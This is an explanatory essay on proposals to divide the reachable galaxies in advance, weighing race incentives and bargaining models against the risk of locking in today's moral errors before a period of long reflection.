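# Dividing the Reachable Universe Early: Does It Lock In Today's Values?

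## The proposal to divide the galaxies in advance, and the worry about it

An advance division of the reachable universe is an agreement about who will have the right to use which stars and galaxies, signed before anybody can travel to them. The parties might be states, companies, religious or political movements, or every living person. A claimant is any person or group existing now that would receive such a right, and the right itself is an allotment. The purpose is to remove the advantage of getting there first. The objection is that the agreement would give almost everything civilisation will ever own to the people of one moment, to use for whatever they happen to value, before moral thinking has had much time to improve.

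The idea has recently appeared in policy writing. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. A supplement to it covers the governance of space. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, people in this scenario receive claims on cosmic resources and may sell them for assets on Earth. In *Space governance*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours also sees promise in working out early how to allocate property beyond Earth.

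### How much there is to divide

The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so a traveller who left today could never reach most of the galaxies that telescopes show. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years. Using a recent estimate of how densely galaxies fill space, he calculates that about 17.5 billion galaxies lie within that distance, and rounds the number up to 20 billion because the estimate is so uncertain. This is less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe, but enough to give each of eight billion people more than two. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the boundary at a redshift of about 1.8 (redshift measures how much expansion has stretched a galaxy's light), which matches Ord's distance.

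Twenty billion galaxies is an upper limit because it assumes travel at the speed of light. For craft that travel at a constant fraction of that speed, the reachable distance shrinks in proportion, and the number of reachable galaxies shrinks with the cube of that distance. At a tenth of light speed, craft could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies. The calculation also assumes the standard cosmological model, in which the energy driving the universe's expansion stays constant. Ord warns that some evidence casts doubt on that model, and that a universe whose expansion did not accelerate would need a new analysis.

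### Why settlement could come soon

The philosopher William MacAskill estimates in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to light speed, to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy beyond it. Armstrong and Sandberg made an earlier estimate of this kind in *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They imagine machines that take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Each new collector powers the making of more, so the work speeds up exponentially and finishes in about 31 years. The swarm then powers fixed launchers that fire probes. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, which has an AI and tools on board and can build copies of itself, and anything else, out of an asteroid.

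Armstrong and Sandberg's least energy-intensive design uses one-kilogram probes travelling at 99% of light speed. These have no braking rockets and rely on cosmic expansion to slow them, which suits only the more distant galaxies. Each probe needs about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules. The design targets 4.13 billion galaxies, fewer than Ord's total, partly because coasting probes lose speed and partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies. They send 40 probes to each galaxy, since collisions with dust will destroy most of them. The resulting 165 billion probes need roughly 9 × 10²⁸ joules, which the Sun emits in four minutes. The collectors waste two thirds of the energy and the launchers waste half of what is left, which brings the time to 24 minutes. The six hours in the title refers to a heavier design, with fusion rockets for braking, that reaches only 762 million galaxies.

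The weak point is the replicator, because nobody has built one and the figure of 30 grams comes from reasoning about what acorns and bacteria already do. With a 500-ton replicator, the size of a conservative design from 1980, the same launches would take between about 750 and 11,400 years of the swarm's output. Even the slowest of these programmes would send probes to more than 60,000 galaxies a year, so a heavy replicator would slow a race considerably but would not remove the reason for one.

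Armstrong and Sandberg expected the necessary technology within the next few millennia. MacAskill expects it much sooner because of AI. If AI systems could do the work of researchers and robots the work of factory workers, a shortage of human labour would no longer limit industry. An earlier paper from Forethought, the research organisation that publishes this work, suggests that output might then double every few years or even months. The probes would also need no human passengers. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill gives his personal judgement that the odds are better than one in three that an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration in which AI improves AI, begins within ten years. Going from advanced AI to dismantling a planet would still be a large step. But the case for thinking about ownership now requires only a fair chance that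 the time available will be too short for careful negotiation.

### Why an unowned prize invites a race

Nobody owns the galaxies. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim sovereignty over celestial bodies but has no procedure for sharing them out, and the biggest space powers stayed out of the 1979 Moon Agreement, which was meant to set stricter rules on resources. If, in practice, whoever arrives first keeps what they find, a government that wants to spend fifty years deciding what to do with the cosmos may lose it to a rival that spends five. So it prepares to launch, its rival notices, and both hurry even though neither wanted to. This gain from moving before others is called the race incentive. It gives parties reason to neglect safety and careful thought, and 80,000 Hours warns that a lack of clear rules could encourage this kind of risky grab.

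On Earth, latecomers have often won land by conquest. MacAskill thinks it plausible that star systems would be far easier to hold than to seize, a condition called defence dominance. The stakes are so high because, in that case, the first distribution could last indefinitely.

An agreed division would remove the reward for arriving first, because a probe that reached somebody else's galaxy would win its owner nothing. This works only if the claimants expect one another to keep the agreement, since any party with doubts will sign and race anyway. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes one way to enforce property rights, which is to put a watchman AI aboard every departing craft. The *AI 2040* supplement mentions this idea in passing. A division might also move the contest earlier, because if shares follow bargaining power, everyone has a reason to gather power before the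 signing. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* says the supplement itself recognizes this danger.

The essay *On owning galaxies* raises a more basic doubt. It argues that there is no reason to think superintelligent AIs would uphold human property rights at all. If that is right, a treaty among humans would not settle who controls the galaxies. Both sides of the dispute over early division assume that someone, human or machine, will be able and willing to enforce the agreement.

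### Four decisions that people run together

"Dividing the universe" sounds like a single act, but it involves four decisions, and the answer to one leaves the others open.

The claimants must decide whether to divide every reachable galaxy at once or divide a small part and leave the rest for a later procedure. The *AI 2040* supplement, according to its LessWrong critic, suggests handing out a tenth of the resources at once, another tenth after a hundred years, another after a thousand, and the rest later still.

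The signatories must also decide when probes leave. They could divide the galaxies today and still wait a century to launch if they also agreed to a launch ban, under which nobody sends settling probes beyond the solar system for now. Cosmic expansion carries galaxies out of reach so slowly relative to the total number that Ord sees no real reason to rush.

Holders might be free to do anything with a share, or they might be bound by rules that forbid cruelty to the beings who live there or forbid selling the share. The LessWrong critic objects most to the freedom to sell, and draws a comparison with post-Soviet Russia, where ordinary citizens received vouchers for shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply. Within a decade, control had passed to a few owners.

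Finally, the claimants must decide whether anyone can change the arrangement later. A treaty might include a procedure for amending it, or a mechanism to prevent amendment. Distance alone does not rule out revision. 80,000 Hours suggests agreements requiring uncrewed missions to be able to respond to messages from Earth after launch, and MacAskill imagines probes that build radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions.

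Treating allotment and launch as the same event creates false choices. 80,000 Hours, for instance, recommend research on allocating property in advance and also say that humanity should plausibly make time for reflection before it does anything irreversible in space. These positions are consistent because galaxies can be allotted without anyone launching. But a launch ban does not remove the worry about early division. If a treaty covers every galaxy and nobody can amend it, waiting a hundred years gives each holder time to think about how to use a share, but does not let anyone change who the holders are.

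### Value lock-in and path-dependence

The worry is usually called value lock-in. Forethought quotes a definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, that compares the world before and after some event. Before the event, powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt a value from outside it. Under this definition, governments could still rise and fall and customs could change, so long as the values of those in charge stayed within the smaller set.

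MacAskill considers this the best available definition of lock-in, but he prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". He objects that "lock-in" suggests a condition nobody can escape, whereas in some of the cases that matter most a ruling group could change its mind at any time but never does. Defining lock-in as any state of society that tends to last doesn't help, because a loose version of that definition includes too much and a strict one excludes, for example, a society stuck in a cycle of boom and bust. There is also no sharp line between lock-in and milder kinds of influence, because the definition he considers best depends on how much uncertainty an event removes, which is a matter of degree.

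Path-dependence means that a late outcome depends on an early event that could have gone differently. MacAskill also requires the effect to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole future and to change that future's expected value.

Under defence dominance, the first distribution of star systems would very likely have lasting effects. Owners could trade or give away their systems, but MacAskill still expects the final distribution to depend heavily on the first. He applies this point to every method of distribution. "Finders keepers" favours whoever is strongest when settlement begins, an auction favours whoever is richest at the time, and a principled procedure may rest on a mistaken principle. Refusing to divide the systems in advance therefore does not avoid path-dependence, because a race to claim them also produces a first distribution. A lasting division would not necessarily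 lock in values, since an owner could keep a galaxy but change their mind about how to use it.

### A division signed in 1700

There is a precedent for dividing territory early and in ignorance. Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493, and *Carving up the future* recounts that within 15 months Spain and Portugal had finished negotiating a line that split the non-Christian world between them. They had no maps of the lands and no agreement that Columbus had found a new continent. The terms reflected the moral outlook of the day, exempting territory under a Christian monarch and making everyone else's available. Other European powers later ignored the line, and the colonies became independent. But the treaty failed because there was no means to enforce it, and advanced AI might supply one, so this history offers limited reassurance.

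Suppose that the great powers of 1700 had divided the reachable universe and had been able to enforce the division. The signatories would have included Louis XIV of France, the Mughal, Ottoman and Qing emperors, and the crowns of Spain and England. Several of the European powers profited from the Atlantic slave trade, and none of the signatories regarded women as the political equals of men. Early modern Europe had executed tens of thousands of people for witchcraft, and the killings had not ended. Enslaved people and most of the peoples of Africa and the Americas would have received no share. The signatories could still have thought the division entirely fair, since each sovereign received a portion without having to fight for it. The example suggests that a generation may be unable to see its own worst errors when it signs. Today's errors might include the treatment of digital minds, whose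 moral status Forethought lists among the questions that society may have to settle soon and could easily get wrong.

How bad the outcome would have been depends on the treaty's terms. If it had granted a thousand galaxies to the crown of France and its successors, to use as they pleased, the French Republic would now hold them and its use of them would reflect three centuries of moral change, although the people left out in 1700 would still have nothing. If it had granted them for the service of the Catholic faith and the Bourbon line, with incorruptible machines to enforce that purpose, hardly any of that moral change would have affected how the galaxies were used, even if the launches had been put off until 2000.

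Supporters of early division argue that a race to claim galaxies would be dangerous and would give the cosmos to whoever moved fastest, and that owners who feel secure can keep thinking about what to do with their shares. Supporters of reflection first, some of whom want a "long reflection" before any irreversible step, argue that ownership would entrench present values before anyone had properly examined them. The two sides disagree about whether owning a share fixes the owner's values, whether later argument and trade could repair a bad first division, how much the world would lose by leaving the race unsettled, and whether a reserve or a power to revise the division could give each side most of what it wants.

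## The case for dividing early

People who favour an early division can admit that today's values are full of mistakes. They argue that almost everyone would be better off with a guaranteed share than with a race for the galaxies, and that claimants will agree to a guarantee most easily while nobody knows who would win the race. A model with two claimants shows when this is true.

### What each side would accept

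Call the claimant with the better odds the leader and the other one the rival. If they race, the leader takes every reachable galaxy with probability p, and the rival takes them all with probability 1 − p. Racing also destroys a fraction c of the prize, through war, accidents or energy wasted on speed. Suppose for now that both sides value galaxies in proportion to their number, so that two are worth exactly twice as much as one. The leader then expects p(1 − c) of the total from racing and will accept any share at least that large. An equal split suits the leader when

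1/2 ≥ p(1 − c).

With p = 0.6 and c = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.48, so the leader signs even though it would probably have won the race. If the race destroys nothing (c = 0), the right-hand side is 0.6, and the leader demands at least 60%.

By the same calculation, the rival needs at least (1 − p)(1 − c), which is 32% when p = 0.6 and c = 0.2. The two can therefore agree on any split that gives the leader between 48% and 68%. The width of that range, 20 points, equals c whatever the odds are. In this simple version, everything the two sides gain by agreeing comes from the destruction they avoid. If c is zero, the only split both would accept gives each side a share equal to its chance of winning.

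So each side's share depends on its expected power. If the leader spends a year building launchers and raises its odds from 60% to 70%, the smallest share it will accept rises from 48% to 56%. The rival has the same reason to build, and their efforts may cancel out. Until the terms are settled, the prospect of a treaty therefore starts a second race, this one for bargaining position.

A fixed rule such as equal shares removes a reason to compete for power, because more power no longer brings more galaxies. But the rule holds only while both sides prefer it to racing. If racing would destroy 20% of the value at stake (c = 0.2), an equal split holds until one side's odds of winning pass 62.5%. This is one argument for settling the terms soon, before either side gets that far ahead.

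### Why a large certain share can beat a gamble on everything

Most claimants probably don't value galaxies in proportion to their number. One galaxy can already satisfy almost any wish for comfort or safety, so a second adds much less. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill compares a guaranteed 80% of a very large pie with an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. The expected amount is the same, but he thinks the guaranteed share is much more desirable. He concludes that promises to share power and benefits would serve America's own interest even if it expected to win a race to superintelligence.

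Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works out an example in which either the United States or China will gain a lead large enough to take almost everything. The winner gets 10,000 units of resources, the loser gets 1, and the race destroys nothing. Each side values its holdings by their logarithm, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. For a side with probability p of winning, the race is therefore worth the same as a guaranteed 10⁴ᵖ units. At even odds that is 100 units, so each government would prefer any guaranteed share above 1% of the total to racing for all of it.

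The table compares the smallest share that the leader would accept under three assumptions.

| Leader's chance of winning | Proportional value, nothing destroyed | Proportional value, 20% destroyed | Logarithmic value, nothing destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 1% |
| 60% | 60% | 48% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 72% | 40% |
| 99% | 99% | 79% | 91% |

If both sides value resources logarithmically, an equal split suits them both until the leader's chance of winning reaches about 92%. Diminishing returns therefore do far more than moderate destruction to make agreement possible.

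The logarithm fits a government that mainly wants its people to be secure and rich, but it fits badly with a movement that wants as many galaxies as possible devoted to its god. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes an argument that people's selfish wants run out quickly as they get richer while their moral wants do not, and it adds that some selfish wants, such as living as long as possible, may not run out either. If that argument is right, the claimants most devoted to an ideal will be the hardest to satisfy with a share. If two claimants each care only about being richer than the other, no split can improve the prospects of both.

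### Signing before anyone knows who will lead

Two powers racing for the reachable universe can both gain from agreeing to divide it before either wins, just as a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy against lightning before it strikes. A power that has already won has no selfish reason to give half of its winnings away. Forethought calculates the two powers' joint gain by starting with the 10,000 units and subtracting the guaranteed amount that each side would accept instead of racing. That gain is 9,800 units at even odds, 6,016 when one side has a 90% chance of winning, and 879 when it has a 99% chance.

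Suppose the odds are even today, and both governments expect next year's news to give one of them a 90% chance. Neither knows which one it will be, so neither expects waiting to improve its odds. But the gain from a deal will fall from 9,800 units to 6,016 either way. The same reasoning applies whatever the current odds. If both sides already use all the evidence they have, they can't expect the odds to move in a particular direction. And because the gain shrinks faster and faster as the odds move away from even, uncertainty about future odds lowers the expected gain from a later deal. A leader might still hold out, since waiting improves its bargaining position. The rival can then offer it a larger share for signing now, because the gain saved by avoiding delay is large enough to cover the increase.

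This part of the argument depends on diminishing returns. If both sides value galaxies in proportion to their number, the gain from a deal is c whatever the odds, and waiting does no harm until someone starts racing.

Uncertainty about the total amount of resources also makes deals possible. In an example from Forethought, two people will each receive 100 units if the total turns out to be large and 10 if it turns out to be small, with even odds. One is cautious and values resources logarithmically, while the other cares only about the expected number of units. The cautious person promises to give the other 30 units if the total is large, in return for 8 if it is small. The other person's expected holdings rise from 55 units to 66, and the cautious person's prospects become as good as a guaranteed 35.5 units, up from 31.6. Once they knew the total, one of them would refuse this deal.

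Not knowing who will win might also make the terms fairer. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that people who choose social arrangements without knowing which position they will occupy, and who maximise expected utility, agree on the arrangement with the largest weighted sum of individual welfare. Two powers with nearly even odds are in a slightly similar situation, and their treaty is less likely to reflect threats than one negotiated after a clear leader has emerged. Forethought accepts that the analogy is imperfect. Neither government knows which of them will win, but each knows that it is not a smaller country such as Bolivia, so their ignorance gives them no reason to look after anyone who is absent from the talks.

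The drawback of signing early is that the treaty must still hold once it becomes obvious who the leader is. A power that signed for 5,000 of the 10,000 units might later find that it has a 99% chance of seizing them all. By the logarithmic calculation, the attempt would then be worth as much to it as a guaranteed 9,120 units, so it would break the treaty unless something stopped it. Sanctions and a bad reputation wouldn't be enough, because the state would be about to own everything.

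Forethought suggests several remedies. The two powers could grow in step, with each punishing small breaches by the other. This works if they can observe each other's strength, if no single breach can be decisive, and if both care enough about future cooperation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty applied related logic by limiting defences against nuclear weapons, which left each side vulnerable and therefore cautious. Governments might also hand retaliation to AI systems that nobody can call off, or jointly build an enforcement force under AI control. But the technologies that let one side break away may be easy to amass in secret, and both sides would have to trust untested enforcement machinery. Forethought is unsure whether such a treaty is possible, though more hopeful than not.

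### Inheritance Day and the *AI 2040* plan

Around 2017, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, proposed giving people tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space. They took the idea, which they call Inheritance Day, from the engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. On a chosen day, every living person receives an equal, permanent share of everything in the universe that nobody yet owns. The distribution happens only once, and people provide for their descendants out of their own holdings.

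The main motive for dividing early is economic. When machines outdo people at every kind of work, human skills will have little or no market value, so anybody without capital would have nothing to offer in exchange. Owners of capital in a fast-growing economy, meanwhile, will earn enormous returns. Governments could redistribute existing wealth, but its owners would resist, whereas space has no owners. Assigning title in advance also avoids the waste of homesteading, in which people acquire land by occupying and developing it and so spend resources on getting there first.

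Peterson and colleagues support the plan with the Coase theorem from economics. If titles are clear and trading costs nothing, owners will keep trading until no further deal could help one of them without hurting another, whatever the initial distribution. The theorem is a good argument for clear titles, but it would apply just as well if one emperor owned most of the galaxies. Its standard of success is what the owners want, and people who start with more have more influence over the result. Equal shares need a separate argument based on fairness.

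They also need a way to measure shares. People may disagree about whether a near galaxy is worth two distant ones, and Peterson and colleagues consider the definition of an equal share unsolved. The researchers point to the rule in which one person cuts and the other chooses, but extending it to billions of people with different tastes is hard. They also recommend holding most of each share in trust and releasing it gradually, because nobody has managed such property before.

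The two-claimant model gives a rough idea of whether a great power would agree to equal shares for everyone. Americans make up about 4% of humanity. If the American government counted its citizens' shares as its own and valued galaxies in proportion to their number, it would accept 4% only if it had almost no chance of winning a race. With the logarithmic values in Forethought's example, it would accept 4% unless its chance of winning exceeded about 65%. Great powers could therefore conceivably agree to equal shares, but only if returns diminish strongly and no power is far ahead.

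Peterson and colleagues add that delay causes losses. They quote the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, who said that humanity loses 50 galaxies a second to its political quarrels. At that rate, all 20 billion reachable galaxies would be lost in about 13 years, so the figure can't be the rate at which cosmic expansion puts galaxies out of reach. The argument about odds is a better reason to act early.

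*AI 2040*, which AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, not a prediction, puts the division much later in its story. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, summarises the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China first move nearly all advanced AI chips into data centres that both can inspect, and then raise the permitted level of AI at the same pace. They also confine AI-driven growth to zones that both monitor. If America's economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, America would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years and could crush its rival. After superintelligence arrives in 2040, AI systems work with human governments to plan the settlement of space.

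The details appear in the epilogue and the space governance supplement. Alexander says the project left them out of the main text because it feared that a discussion of which type of auction should decide who gets how many galaxies would put off officials in Washington. Under the supplement, people might have to wait before selling their claims. In the passage that Forethought quotes, watchman AIs on departing probes would stop a colony from launching probes to seize what belongs to others. Commentators on the two documents report further terms, including a tenth of the resources for people who have behaved altruistically and rights that would hold everywhere. According to the supplement, even defining torture and slavery precisely may require help from superintelligent AI.

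In terms of the model, these controls on chips and growth keep p close to one half until the division. That deals with the worst temptation to break an agreement and leaves time for better advice before anyone allots galaxies. But the powers must cooperate for more than a decade before they settle who owns what. Alexander himself warns that such cooperation may not last, since the American and Russian treaties on nuclear arms held for a few decades and the nuclear deal with Iran for barely two years. An auction would also revive the incentive to accumulate wealth beforehand. Signing in the 2020s would avoid the long wait but fix shares when people know less.

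### Division as insurance against moral error

There is also an impartial reason to divide, separate from what claimants want for themselves. If one ruler or ideology takes everything and is badly wrong about what matters, nearly all the good that could have been done with the galaxies is lost. If a hundred different claimants hold shares, some may get it right. Forethought makes the related point in *Beyond Existential Risk* that when groups with different values split the cosmos, the value of the future may fall almost anywhere between nothing and the best possible, depending on how much goes to those who aim at what is really best.

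The philosopher Harry Lloyd defends a similar approach for a single person in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. Lloyd imagines a banker who plans to give most of her earnings to charity. She is 60% confident in a moral theory that favours global health and 40% confident in one that favours future generations. Lloyd thinks she should divide her donations 60 to 40, as if each theory owned a share of her money in proportion to her confidence in it.

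The best-known rival method, maximising expected moral value, gives a different answer. In Lloyd's illustration, a dollar to a theory's preferred cause is worth five dollars to the other cause under that theory. If h is the percentage that goes to global health, the donations are worth 100 + 4h under the first theory and 500 − 4h under the second. Weighting these by her confidence in each theory, 60% and 40%, gives 260 + 0.8h. This total rises with h, so she should give everything to global health. A small advantage in confidence is enough to send the whole budget to one cause, because the last dollar to a cause counts as much as the first in the formula.

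Lloyd considers the objection that splitting is just a habit of mind. Investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, and those offered the reverse do the opposite, which looks irrational. He replies that his intuition about the banker survives reflection much better, and that uncertainty about morality differs in kind from uncertainty about facts. Even if he is right, his theory gives limited support to a treaty about galaxies, because the banker's shares depend on how likely each theory is to be true, while a treaty's would depend on population, wealth or military strength. The number of people who hold a view when the treaty is signed may be as poor a guide to its truth as the number of bond funds is to the merits of bonds.

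The insurance argument also depends on how value grows with resources. Suppose one claimant has the right values and would win a race with probability s, and a treaty would guarantee that claimant a share s. If value rises in proportion to resources, both options have an expected value of s times the best possible outcome, because the race yields nothing if that claimant loses. In that case the treaty makes the result less variable but no better on average. If returns diminish, division does better. For example, if value grew with the square root of resources, a quarter of the galaxies would yield half of the possible value, while a one-in-four chance at all of them would yield a quarter on average.

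Many moral theories count each additional good life fully, however many others there are, although common sense suggests that returns diminish. Forethought describes a future in which a hundred billion happy people live in freedom and peace on a restored Earth, and grants that this seems to have a large part of the value that any future could have. But even if total value levels off, returns may be roughly constant over the range humanity can affect. If the universe already contains a great many alien civilisations, everything humanity does is a small addition to a large total, so each further good life adds almost as much value as the one before.

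Dividing early could also be better than racing if a race would destroy some of the resources or favour bad values. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that competition for new resources may reward whoever is least conscientious. Suppose decent claimants would get 40% of the galaxies under a treaty but have a 25% chance of winning them all in a race. The treaty then gives them an expected share 15 percentage points larger, which makes it better even if each extra galaxy is worth as much as the last. The comparison reverses if the side leading the race is the more decent one, and each side is likely to think it is the more decent.

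The case for dividing early is hardest to make when some claimants would use their galaxies for something terrible. Suppose nine tenths of the cosmos is enough to produce all the possible good, worth +1, while suffering grows in proportion to resources, so that a wholly cruel cosmos is worth −20. If cruel claimants receive a tenth, the total is certain to be 1 − 2 = −1. If the claimants race for the whole cosmos instead, and the cruel ones have a one-in-ten chance of winning it, the expected value is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. Division is slightly better on average, but it guarantees a bad future, whereas the race would lead to a good one nine times out of ten. A treaty would then be good insurance only if it forbade cruelty in every allotment as well as settling who owns each one.

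## The case for moral reflection before any division

A treaty that forbids cruelty can forbid only what its signatories recognise as cruel. The sovereigns of 1700 could have signed such a ban in good conscience and gone on profiting from slavery. People who want moral reflection to come before any division start from this problem, and their argument has four premises:

1. Present values probably contain grave errors.
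2. Reflection tends to find and correct some of those errors.
3. Dividing the galaxies makes later correction harder.
4. Humanity can afford to wait.

The first two premises do not settle the matter, which also depends on whether a treaty would hinder correction and what would be lost by delay. Each of these questions needs its own evidence. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) compares society today to molten glass, which can take many shapes but might cool and set. A critical blog post, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), calls it contentious that society is so easy to shape now and that it will become rigid later.

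### Errors that a society cannot see

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) gives two arguments that modern liberal societies are probably committing some enormous wrong without knowing it. One is an induction from history. Nearly every recorded society has oppressed people on irrelevant grounds, exploited foreigners or tortured prisoners, and Williams suspects that many of those responsible sincerely thought they were behaving well. Men who denied their wives and daughters a fair chance in life said honour required it. The Romans kept slaves and crucified people, but thought themselves civilised because they had given up human sacrifice. Giving it up was real progress, but they could not have known how much more progress remained to be made.

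Intelligence and moral seriousness offer little protection against moral error. In a 2018 interview quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was deeply committed to ethics and far ahead of his time on many questions but defended slavery because he thought some people could not have good lives without it.

Williams thinks the present generation is unlikely to be the exception, because the first generation to get everything right will probably have had parents who got nearly everything right, and his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. A more serious objection is that the induction judges the past by present standards. Many earlier societies would be appalled by the modern world's loss of honour and martial virtue. But this doesn't show that present values are right, because if one of those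 earlier societies was right, the present is wrong. The remaining possibility is that no society is ever right or wrong about morality, which is a separate objection.

The treatment of animals may be the clearest candidate for a present-day moral error. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the collection *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse write that tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year. They think this suffering may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries.

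Williams's other argument rests on probability rather than history. Suppose a person considers 15 possible moral catastrophes, such as abortion, the number of people in prison and neglect of the world's poor, and is 95% confident about each that it is not a catastrophe. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. The person should then think it more likely than not that at least one catastrophe is under way, even if they cannot say which.

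Williams's figure depends on the assumption that the errors are independent. He points out that many possible errors exclude each other. Society might be punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently, for example, but not both. If all 15 errors excluded one another, the chance of avoiding every one would fall to 25%. If they tended to occur together, the chance would rise, reaching 95% in the extreme case where a society makes either all 15 or none. The figure is therefore only an illustration, but his list of errors is also short. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that religious, conservative, socialist, environmentalist and cosmopolitan views all imply that the world is in the middle of a moral catastrophe, though they disagree about what it is.

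This weakens the argument that a division insures against moral error. A treaty can spread the galaxies only among the moral views that exist when the claimants sign it, so a view nobody has thought of yet gets nothing unless someone who holds galaxies later adopts it. Williams makes a similar point about hedging in general, arguing that precautions against one error often increase the risk of the opposite error and that nobody can take specific precautions against a mistake nobody has considered. He recommends faster intellectual progress and institutions that can change course quickly.

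Williams's example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which the United States Congress passed in 1861 but the states did not ratify. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject. Because the southern states were seceding out of fear of abolition, the amendment might have prevented the Civil War. Williams thinks peace would not have justified it, and that even defenders of slavery should have allowed for the possibility that they were wrong. An early division of the galaxies would also secure peace by settling something permanently, though a division that fixed only ownership would settle less than the amendment.

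### How one mistake can spoil a good future

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a model in which one serious error in present values could greatly reduce the value of the future. In the model, that value is the product of several independent factors, each scored between 0 and 1. The factors might be how happy people are, how free they are, how varied their lives are, how well they treat digital minds, and how they allocate space. Because the scores are multiplied, a civilisation that got nine things right and one badly wrong could lose much more than a tenth of the value it could have had.

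Suppose there are five factors and the future scores 0.8 on each. Its value is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or about a third of the best possible. If value were the average of the factors, the same future would be worth 0.8. A future with four perfect scores and a zero also averages 0.8, but its product is zero. Farming digital minds like cattle could have this effect in an otherwise admirable civilisation.

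Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider a case where each of five factors is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected value of the future is then (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, while one better than 99.9% of them is worth about 0.48. People in a mediocre future might be perfectly content, since a future can score low in the model without its inhabitants noticing what is missing.

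The result depends heavily on the number of factors. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a commentary on the essays, notes that with hundreds of factors the average future would be worth a vanishingly small fraction of the best one. Nobody knows the right number, and a pessimist can always add more. It is also doubtful that the factors are independent, because a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably handle other questions well too. If one random draw set all five scores together, the expected value would be 1/6, more than five times the value with separate draws.

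But the link between the factors also gives a reason to reflect. Perfecting one factor in the worked example, from 0.8 to 1, raises the value of the future from 0.33 to 0.41. If better judgement raised all five factors from 0.8 to 0.9, the value would rise to 0.59. The model doesn't show that reflection would have this effect, only that a general improvement would be worth a great deal. People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but engineers routinely build aircraft.

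### Whether reflection corrects errors

The main evidence that reflection works is past moral progress. In a comment on Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord says he is optimistic because philosophy, politics, civil society and religion have together produced dramatic improvements over about three thousand years. For much of that time, only a few scattered people had the education and freedom to think about such questions. He expects the process to succeed if humanity removes the traps it could get stuck in and allows enough time.

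Dai is less confident. He thinks people are bad at philosophy, easy to manipulate, strongly motivated by status, and unaware of how incompetent they are. More time to think would not necessarily fix these problems, and he finds it mysterious that humans have made moral progress at all. One commenter on the essay doesn't find it mysterious, and argues that technology made it easier to be decent. For example, a rich person in 2026 can pay for help with chores and has no use for slaves. If that is the whole explanation, centuries of debate might achieve little without continued economic growth.

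Discoveries have helped improve moral views. *Notes on the Possibility of Moral Progress* suggests that the theory of evolution supported concern for animals by showing that humans are not a separate kind of being, and that medicine undermined the belief that certain diseases are divine punishments. The essay also says that nobody has a theory of what makes a moral argument good, as opposed to persuasive. Without one, a society that changed its mind after long debate could not easily tell whether it had corrected an error or been persuaded by clever rhetoric.

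Correcting an error also takes more than finding it. Williams imagines a philosopher who knows that conscious beings deserve protection, a scientist who knows that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer who can design nets that spare them. Dolphins benefit only once the three talk to each other and then persuade the fishermen, or a legislature that can regulate fishing. Philosophers have argued against factory farming since the 1970s, for example, but it continues on a vast scale.

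*For A Deep Reflection*, a recent defence of reflecting first, argues without relying on history that if more careful thought would not improve big decisions, then less thought probably would. Otherwise, people would already be reflecting by exactly the right amount, which would be a coincidence. Few people believe that less thought would be better. This is a fair reply to somebody who thinks that further reflection is useless, but it does not settle how much reflection is worthwhile, because the benefits could be real and still too small to justify a long wait. Historically, reflection has helped to correct some grave errors, usually slowly and with help from other changes, which supports a modest version of the claim that more thought improves decisions.

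### The long reflection

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives the best-known proposal for organising such a period. Humanity would first reach existential security, a condition in which the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. It would then enter the long reflection and take its time to decide what kind of future to aim for before building it. According to passages reproduced in *Reading List Preview* (2022), people would ideally find the true answer to which future is best, "if truth is applicable to moral questions". Failing that, they would look for the answer that an ideal process of reflection would converge on. If that proved impossible too, they would seek the best compromise between the remaining views.

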